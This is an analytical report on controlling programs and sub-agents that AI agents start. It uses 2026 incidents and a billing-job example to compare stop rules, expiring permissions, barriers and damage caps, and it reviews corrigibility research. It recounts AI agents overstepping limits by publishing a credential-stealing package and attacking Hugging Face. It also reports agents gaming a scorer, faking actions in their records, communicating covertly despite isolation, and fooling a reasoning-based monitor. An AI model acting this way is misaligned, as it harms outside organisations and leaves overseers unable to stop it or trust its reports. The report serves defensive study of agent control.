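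A control that adds a few milliseconds to each action would fall far below any of these limits. Cutting off internet access during training might not, because a model that can't look things up or practise on live websites may learn less. OpenAI now accepts that risk, which suggests that it considers another escape worse. So much bad publicity may also have left the company little choice.

The calculation depends on several things that nobody outside OpenAI can check. The two pauses covered different work, so a day of one may not have been worth the same as a day of the other. Some staff presumably did useful work during them, and the September search for flaws would have taken time whenever OpenAI did it. OpenAI hasn't published what the pauses cost it. It's also unclear whether any practical control would have caught the configuration error, since a strict rule doesn't prevent mistakes in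 setting up the software that enforces it.

Strict inheritance might not have prevented the September escape. The research model got out through a badly configured system, and there is no public evidence that anything it had started was still running after a stop. But inheritance might have made the pause narrower. If OpenAI could have stopped one research run and everything it had started, and shown that nothing was left running, it would have had less reason to stop similar work elsewhere. Other runs may have had the same weakness, though, in which case a wider pause would still have been sensible.

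Weak control delays a company only if the company responds to the failures. A rival that had the same escape in September but kept training would have gained 11 days on OpenAI. Much of the harm from weak control also falls on others. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and whatever those organisations spent on checking their systems doesn't appear in OpenAI's costs. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on control, even if the pauses led it to spend more than before.

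## Two incidents of 2026 in which agents' work escaped their operators

Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 are the clearest examples of weak control harming outsiders. In one, an Anthropic model published a malicious program that ran on 15 computers belonging to other organisations. In the other, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Both happened while the companies were testing how well their models could attack computer systems, and the models lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have. The incidents therefore don't reliably indicate how often an accounts agent would misbehave, but they are a good guide to which controls work when an agent does.

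A company can restrict an agent by giving it a rule, such as "start nothing that people can't stop", or by enforcing a limit from outside, such as a password that expires at six o'clock. A rule works only if the agent recognises that it applies and obeys it. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it fails if the agent finds a way around it. Each kind of restriction failed at least once in these incidents.

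### A package on other people's computers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the internet connection open. Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations, and Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

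The incident most relevant to inheritance began when Claude Mythos 5 read a document that told the made-up company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that automatically install new packages to check them. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that firm's live database.

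PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the package, so the company had no part in the removal, and its disclosure doesn't give the date of the removal. The run ended when its session timed out, while the model was preparing another package. Anthropic staff found the incident on 24 July while searching the records of 141,006 test runs, a review they had begun the day before in response to OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. They had already stopped all cyber tests, and on 27 July they told the test firm and began contacting the affected organisations.

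The package's code ran on machines that Anthropic could not switch off, so strict inheritance would have forbidden the package if the rule covered plain programs as well as agents. A rule that covered only agents would have allowed it.

Applied literally, the broader rule would also forbid a programmer's agent from publishing a useful free library, because it would run on thousands of machines the programmer can't reach. But people who install a library know what they are running and can remove it. A more sensible test would be whether the owner of each machine has agreed to run the program and can stop it. The malicious package fails that test, and it would have been wrong even with a working stop control, because its purpose was to steal credentials.

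### Whether the model would have obeyed

Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if this were the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated. A rule about descendants might well have failed in the same way, because the model could have reasoned that a program on simulated machines can't hurt anyone and hardly needs a stop control.

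In July, Anthropic attributed the attack largely to this false belief. In a later assessment, it withdrew that explanation and found that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

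The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as it had without the signs. Telling the model unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet stopped the original upload, but in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

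Reminding the model of the rules worked well, but only very briefly. The researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how recently the model had seen it.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions. A rule given at the start might work better than these figures suggest, because the model would read it before it had settled on a plan. The original instructions set no limits on where the model could look, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept it off the internet. Other AI models graded the replays, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the exact percentages.

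Newer models behave better, but not well enough for a company to rely on a rule alone. In a simulated test with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One model in the original incidents, an internal research prototype, stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays of that moment.

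### What an outside limit would have done

Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A gate on outgoing connections, like the one tested with the six frameworks, could also have prevented them.

The session's time limit helped less. It probably stopped the model from publishing another package, but the model had already published the first at around action 1,400. A limit of 1,000 actions would have ended the run before then, but it would also have cut off legitimate work that needed longer. No limit on the agent could recall the package after publication, though PyPI could remove it because it controlled the registry.

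Outside limits that depend on the agent's own account of what it is doing are also weaker than those that don't, such as a closed network connection. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

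### The agents that were meant to work alone

OpenAI's incident began with a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal store of software packages, although each was supposed to work in isolation.

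METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents assigned work to the rest.

METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had worked out the hidden answers within hours, but thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records and warns that it may have missed some of the errors they made in doing so.

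OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier, as the dates show.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the package store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt store |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
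| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stop at about the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and blocks the test completely |

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems six days before OpenAI began to stop the tests. It did so without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

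### Why stopping single agents was not enough

The agent that started the main message board had little budget left after about ten hours. It passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent then organised hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent after the handover would have achieved almost nothing.

The sudden stop on 12 July reduced activity considerably. METR couldn't establish the cause, but thinks an outside process probably ended the agents. The remaining agents continued without the main coordinators, and early on 13 July they copied private source code from Hugging Face.

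Agents also left orphaned programs, which kept running after the agents that started them had ended. One, on Hugging Face's machines, checked for new instructions every five seconds. Others waited for an agent to submit its answer and, after that agent had ended, sent information about the scorer back to the board.

On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then had to remove 22 administrator accounts, disable 311 folders of messages and rebuild the affected systems. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later it found another version still in use.

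Clearing the store in early July hadn't been enough either, because the main research model had been trained while an earlier message board existed. OpenAI found that the training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. After the rebuild, agents using that model soon found another way to leave messages.

### Descendants and recruits

Strict inheritance would have forbidden the program on Hugging Face's machines, since nobody at OpenAI could reliably stop it. But the rule wouldn't have covered the recruitment of hundreds of agents, which made the attack so large. OpenAI had started all of them, so none was another's descendant. When METR sampled 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

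The rule could be widened to cover any agent that works at another's request, as OpenAI's delegation rule for third parties arguably does. It seems simpler to withdraw permission for the group of tests that started the work. Every agent had permission to run because of those tests, so this should stop them all, regardless of which agent recruited which. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests by task, type of agent or type of work.

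The agents probably wouldn't have obeyed a rule on descendants. They had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and METR found that they joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Checking compliance from the agents' records would also have been hard, because about 7% of those METR examined contained faked actions. The fakes it found were small experiments, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

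Some evidence suggests that better instructions help. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it supplies with its coding product cut agents' tendency to break into out-of-scope systems by a factor of more than 100. The same reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. The attack would have been much smaller, but it might still have succeeded, because one agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and one agent first got the company's servers to reveal private files.

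### The limits that held and the ones that didn't

OpenAI was already enforcing an important limit by denying the agents direct internet access, but they got out through the shared package store. The limit on each agent therefore depended on the security of the services that all of them could reach. Until July, many agents also used the same credential for the store, which made it hard to withdraw one agent's access without affecting the rest.

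Time limits on individual agents would not have solved the problem, because one agent could pass its work to the next, but a limit on the whole test might have. The first agents in METR's records started at about nine in the evening on 7 July, and Hugging Face's servers first revealed private files nearly 80 hours later. A three-day limit would have ended the test before then. The limit would also have had to cover the agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, and the store would have had to be cleared before any new test began, or later agents could have continued the earlier agents' work.

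Withdrawing credentials worked even on agents that Hugging Face had no way to contact. After it cut off access on 13 July, some agents found that their keys no longer worked and decided to wait, and one told the others that its key was dead. The cutoff came two days late, but it didn't require any agent to agree that the attack should end.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if its monitors raise a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The new rule will sometimes interrupt harmless tests, but it might have prevented the June attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although that is easier to claim now that it knows what to look for.

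### The same failure in an ordinary job

A business is more likely to lose money to a program that keeps retrying than to an agent that attacks strangers. Suppose that at 2 a.m. the accounts agent leaves a program running to look up payments through a service that charges five cents a request. The service stops returning useful answers but still charges, and the program retries every two seconds. By the time the clerk arrives at nine, the program has made 12,600 requests and spent $630.

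An instruction to spend no more than $50 may not prevent this. The program can't read the instruction, so the limit works only if the agent wrote it into the code. If the finance department instead gives the program a prepaid $50 account, the requests stop after about 33 minutes, even if the agent finished hours ago and nobody knows the program exists.

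## Five weaker rules applied to one nightly job

A prepaid account doesn't let anyone stop a program, but it limits what the program can cost. Under strict inheritance, that limit can't replace a stop control, though many companies might accept it as a substitute. Weaker rules like this are easiest to compare when they are all applied to the same job. The job's figures are illustrative.

The accounts agent writes a billing check, a program with no AI in it that runs at 2 a.m. every night. For each of 400 customers, the program reads the account in the company's database and emails a reminder of what the customer owes. It sends 20 emails a minute, so it finishes at 2.20. At 2.05 it also sends a supplier a list of 30 disputed charges. The supplier's system checks them one at a time for $5 each and finishes at 2.30. It has no cancel command.

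One night the program doubles every amount. At 2.10 a customer in another time zone complains, and the clerk on call tells the accounts agent to stop. By then 200 wrong emails have gone out and the supplier has checked six charges. Each wrong email will take somebody three minutes to correct and apologize for, so those already sent will take ten hours. Sending the remaining 200 would add another ten hours, and the remaining 24 checks would cost $120.

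Assume that under each rule the company has only the controls that the rule requires.

### What strict inheritance forbids

Strict inheritance applies before the program runs. The agent must set up the check so that the clerk can delete the schedule and end a run in progress. The rule forbids any call to the supplier's system, because nobody at the company can stop that system. A literal reading would also forbid the emails if the company used an outside mail provider, so this example assumes that the company runs its own mail server. At 2.10 the clerk's command ends the run, and at most one more email goes out.

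Losing the supplier costs far more than adding the stop control. The rule limits only what the AI starts, so a clerk could send the list at nine each morning. That would take ten minutes a day, or about 42 hours a year, and the results would arrive seven hours later. The clerk has no cancel command either, so the supplier would be no easier to stop and the same money would be at risk once the list was sent.

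### Exempting plain programs

The company's rule could cover only descendants that choose their own actions, such as sub-agents. This is somewhat reasonable, because a sub-agent can respond to a refusal by trying something else, while a short billing program follows the same steps every night, and a programmer can read them. Exempting other descendants would also have saved Sumner from tracking the 10,000 processes that one of Bun's tests starts.

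In the billing job, however, the rule has nothing left to cover. The agent stops at 2.10, but the program keeps running. The remaining 200 emails go out, the supplier finishes its checks, and 400 more wrong emails follow the next night unless somebody finds the schedule. The company saves perhaps half an hour of programming and spends ten more hours on apologies after the first night alone.

The package that Claude Mythos 5 published shows that a predictable program can still be harmful. The exemption also gives an agent a reason to use a program in place of a sub-agent. And it allows the supplier call if ordinary software checks the charges but forbids it if an AI agent does, even though the company can't stop either one. The agent making the call may not know which of them does the checking.

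Exempting programs according to what they can reach would be better. A program hardly needs a stop control if it has no passwords or network access and can't change anything that another program acts on. A program that sorts old invoices into a file would be exempt, but the billing check would not. This rule also avoids most of the difficulty that Hudson and others had in defining a new agent.

### Letting everything expire

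Another rule would let any descendant run, provided its permission expires unless renewed. Suppose the program's mail password lasts five minutes, and a control service renews it every minute while the check is on an approved list. The clerk takes the check off the list at 2.10, and the emails stop by 2.15, after at most 100 more. The next night's run can't send anything. The supplier's checks continue, but they end on their own at 2.30 and can't restart without a new request, which seems close enough to an expiring permission. The company has to accept that a good run could halt if the control service fails for more than four minutes.

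Having a person confirm each job from time to time would catch forgotten ones, but with enough jobs the confirmations can become automatic too. Suppose a manager must confirm each of the company's 500 approved jobs every quarter. On the last day of the quarter, the manager might open the list and click one button to confirm them all without reviewing any.

The company could remove the button and spread the jobs over the quarter. The manager would then have about eight a day, few enough to read, and any job the manager ignored would lapse. The company could also add an occasional fake job, such as a weekly report for a department that closed last year. If the manager confirms the fake, the other confirmations are probably unreliable. Neither the agent nor anything it started should be able to confirm a job.

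### Blocking effects instead of processes

Under the barrier rule, a process may keep running but can cause no further protected effects. When the clerk withdraws the check's permission at 2.10, the mail server rejects all its later emails. The program keeps preparing emails until 2.20, but none of these are delivered, and the same happens the next night. This wastes a few pennies' worth of computing and fills a log with error messages.

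Read literally, this rule forbids the call to the supplier, just as strict inheritance does. Each check costs $5, so each is a protected effect, and the company can't put a barrier inside the supplier's system. A clerk therefore has to send the list every morning.

The rule also depends on someone identifying every effect that matters. Zhu and Wang point out that a single task can create remote subtasks, reservations and webhooks, which are instructions for another system to call back when something happens. Suppose the billing program also marks each account as overdue just before emailing the customer. Nobody thought to put a barrier there, because the mark is only a note in the company's own database. After the stop, the billing program marks another 200 accounts. At six the dispatch program reads the marks and holds back those customers' deliveries.

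To catch this, the company could block every change that nobody has listed as harmless, though some good programs would then fail on their first night. It could also end the program soon after the barrier goes up. If the clerk's command raised the barrier at once and ended the program a minute later, the program would have time to finish the entry it was writing but could mark only 20 more accounts.

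### Capping the damage

A damage cap lets the agent start something that nobody can stop, provided the worst outcome would cost no more than a set amount, say $200. Nobody can stop the supplier's thirty checks, but at $5 each they come to $150, so the agent may send the list. The email program doesn't qualify, because correcting 400 wrong emails would take 20 hours and cost $600 at $30 an hour, so it needs a stop control. At 2.10 the emails stop while the supplier's checks continue, at a cost of up to $120. Somebody has to spend perhaps a quarter of an hour working out the worst cases.

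The limit has to come from something the agent can't change, such as a prepaid account with the supplier. The agent's own estimate of the worst case would be unreliable, because a mistake in its code could also make the estimate wrong.

Requests that each fall under a small cap can add up to a large loss. Fifty requests of $150 would each pass the test and together put $7,500 at risk. They could easily go wrong on the same night, because one bug in the agent's work might affect them all. An agent could also get a $2,000 order past the test by splitting it into ten requests.

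One shared budget would prevent both problems. It would limit this total:

*amount at risk = sum of the worst cases of all unstoppable work still in progress*

With a budget of $1,000, the agent could have six of the $150 requests open at once. It could send a seventh only after a supplier confirmed that one of the six had finished. Splitting a large order would not get around the budget, because every part would count towards the same total. The company would still need a monthly spending limit, since a $150 request every night comes to $4,500 a month even if no two overlap.

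Some damage can't sensibly be given a monetary value. If the program sent the supplier every customer's bank details, no refund would undo the harm. A cap suits fees and orders, but an agent that stays under it still shouldn't be allowed to send personal data to a system that nobody can stop.

### Handing the job to a person

The agent could also hand the check over to the billing team. A named engineer takes charge of its schedule, passwords and stop control, and moves it to the team's server. The check then belongs to the team and no longer depends on the accounts agent. Companies often want this. If the clerk had stopped the agent for an unrelated reason, all 400 customers would still have received their reminders.

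On the bad night, adoption causes a delay. The clerk stops the agent, sees that emails are still going out and calls the on-call engineer. The engineer ends the run at 2.16, after 120 more emails have gone out. The supplier's checks continue, and the team is responsible for the bill. Suppose adoption takes an hour of the engineer's time, plus fifteen minutes every quarter to review the program.

Someone can easily adopt a program by signing for it without understanding it. A team leader who receives thirty programs on a Friday afternoon, each with a clear summary by the agent that wrote it, will probably sign for them all, like the overloaded code reviewers in the study by He and colleagues. The agent would then not be responsible for the programs, and nobody on the team would know how to stop them at night.

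The company can guard against this by testing the engineer before the adoption counts. The engineer has to stop and restart the check without the agent's help and state what the check can read, send and spend, but doesn't have to understand every line. An unannounced drill once a year would show whether the engineer could still stop and restart it. If the engineer failed the drill or left the company, the check would become the agent's descendant again, with all the limits on descendants, until somebody else adopted it.

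| Rule | What continues after 2.10 | What the company gives up | Time until the emails stop | Staff time the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict inheritance | At most one email | Overnight supplier checks | Seconds | 10 minutes every working day |
| Exempt plain programs | 200 emails, the supplier's checks and all later runs | Any assured way to stop the program | No stop | None in advance |
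| Expiry unless renewed | Up to 100 emails and the supplier's checks | Some good runs, if the control service fails | Up to 5 minutes | A few minutes a year |
| Barrier on effects | At most one email, and the program until 2.20 | Overnight supplier checks | Seconds | 10 minutes every working day |
| Damage cap | At most one email and the supplier's checks | Up to $120 in fees | Seconds | 15 minutes once |
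| Adoption | 120 emails and the supplier's checks | A stop through the agent | 6 minutes | An hour, then 15 minutes a quarter |

### Using the rules together

The rules fail in different places, so a company can use some to cover gaps in others. Suppose the billing team has adopted the check and given the clerk on call a command that raises a barrier at the mail server and then ends the program. The mail password expires after five minutes, and the supplier's fees count towards a shared budget.

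At 2.10 the clerk uses the command, and at most one more email goes out. If the command never reaches the mail server, the password expires by 2.15. The barrier doesn't cover the supplier, but the budget has already limited that loss. The control service can't renew the password forever, because the engineer who adopted the check has to confirm it every quarter. If that engineer signed without reading anything, the barrier and the budget still work.

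Adopting the check and setting its cap would take a little over two hours of staff time in the first year, compared with about 42 hours for sending the supplier's list by hand. This excludes the work of connecting programs to the barrier, which a company would probably spread over many jobs. If the same engineer adopts the check, confirms it and sets its budget, one careless person can undermine three controls, so someone in finance should probably set the budget.

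### An agent that wants people in control

All these rules, including strict inheritance, settle in advance what an agent may leave running. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would rather change the agent's goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training an AI with one overriding aim, to keep its principal (the person it answers to) able to understand, direct and correct it. In *0. CAST*, the overview of a longer series, Harms argues that the various signs of corrigibility all come from this one simple idea, which he considers a better training target than a balanced list of properties.

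Some of Harms's examples concern things an AI builds or delegates. In one, a person tells the agent to build a computer-chip factory and to copy itself to speed up the work. The agent first warns of the risks, then tests whether each copy is also corrigible. It needs no separate rule about descendants, because an uncorrectable copy would reduce the person's control. In another, a laundry service would be cheaper, but the principal isn't available to discuss the plan, so the agent does the washing itself.

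An agent like this would probably treat the supplier the same way. If nobody had mentioned the supplier and nobody was available to ask, it would leave the disputed charges for the morning. Potham and Harms also want the agent to ask for advice before irreversible or ambiguous decisions, so it would check with the clerk before scheduling 400 emails that nobody can unsend. Checking at five in the afternoon would take the clerk a couple of minutes.

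Judgement could also help where no rule applies. Potham and Harms describe an agent that finds a refrigerator door open. Somebody may have left it open on purpose, but the agent closes it and says so, because closing the door is easy to reverse, unlike letting the food spoil. If the accounts agent had been monitoring the first minute of emails and noticed the doubled amounts, the same reasoning would have led it to pause the run and alert the clerk. Only 20 customers would have received wrong bills by then, which would have saved nine of the ten hours of apologies.

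An agent can also satisfy all the rules without leaving anybody in control. It could give the billing check a name nobody would recognise and describe the stop command on page 40 of a manual. An agent trying to keep the clerk in control would make the command easy to find.

So far, this is a research plan. Potham and Harms propose experiments on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but report no results. Harms has since discarded his mathematical definition of the aim because he found it could reward an agent for doing enormous harm, though he still favours the general approach. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the same institute, doubts that attempting this approach would make an early superintelligent AI behave any better.

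The aim of keeping people in control also doesn't settle whose control matters when they disagree, for example if the clerk says stop at 2.10 and the billing engineer says carry on. Potham and Harms list such conflicts among the things to test. A company can settle them in advance with an ordinary rule, such as that anyone on call may stop a job but only its owner may restart it.

Even an agent with perfect motives can't give a plain program judgement. Whether the billing check stops at 2.10 depends on what control the agent built into it earlier and whether that control works. Potham and Harms don't rely on motives alone either. They want technical limits on certain harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. They also want principals to be certified, which would be sensible to require of engineers who adopt programs.

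### The case for staying strict

Soares and colleagues also thought that an agent's motives mattered more than the barriers around it, but they wrote that failing to produce corrigible agents seemed reason enough to give up on a project. They were also dissatisfied with the idea of adding penalties to an agent's goal, including a penalty for building new agents without shutdown buttons.

Such penalties leave loopholes, and an agent that already has a reason to deceive people will search for them. Soares and colleagues considered it a mistake to build a system that does this, even if the search is likely to fail. They compared it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil.

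The same reasoning applies to the weaker rules. Each one contains a term that somebody must define, such as "protected effect" or "worst possible damage", and an agent can look for actions just outside the definition. Combining the rules gives the agent more definitions to get around. Strict inheritance has fewer, but somebody still has to define what counts as starting a process. OpenAI's agents recruited hundreds of others for the attack on Hugging Face without starting any of them.

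Mitchell and colleagues argue for a more drastic answer in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which is not to build highly autonomous agents. Such a ban would remove the agents best able to look for loopholes, but even an agent with very little autonomy can leave behind a schedule that everybody forgets. The ban might make no difference to the billing check, because people could set its steps, schedule and spending in advance.

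A company that allows exceptions can watch for signs that an agent is looking for loopholes. Suppose the accounts agent's requests to suppliers have always ranged from $20 to $150, and one night it sends five for $199 each. Every request is within the $200 cap, and together they are just within the $1,000 budget. If Soares and colleagues are right that searching for loopholes is itself a fault, the company should stop the agent and find out why the requests changed. Until it knows, it should go back to strict inheritance, with no exceptions. If it finds that a supplier raised its price to $199, the company has lost a few nights of checks.
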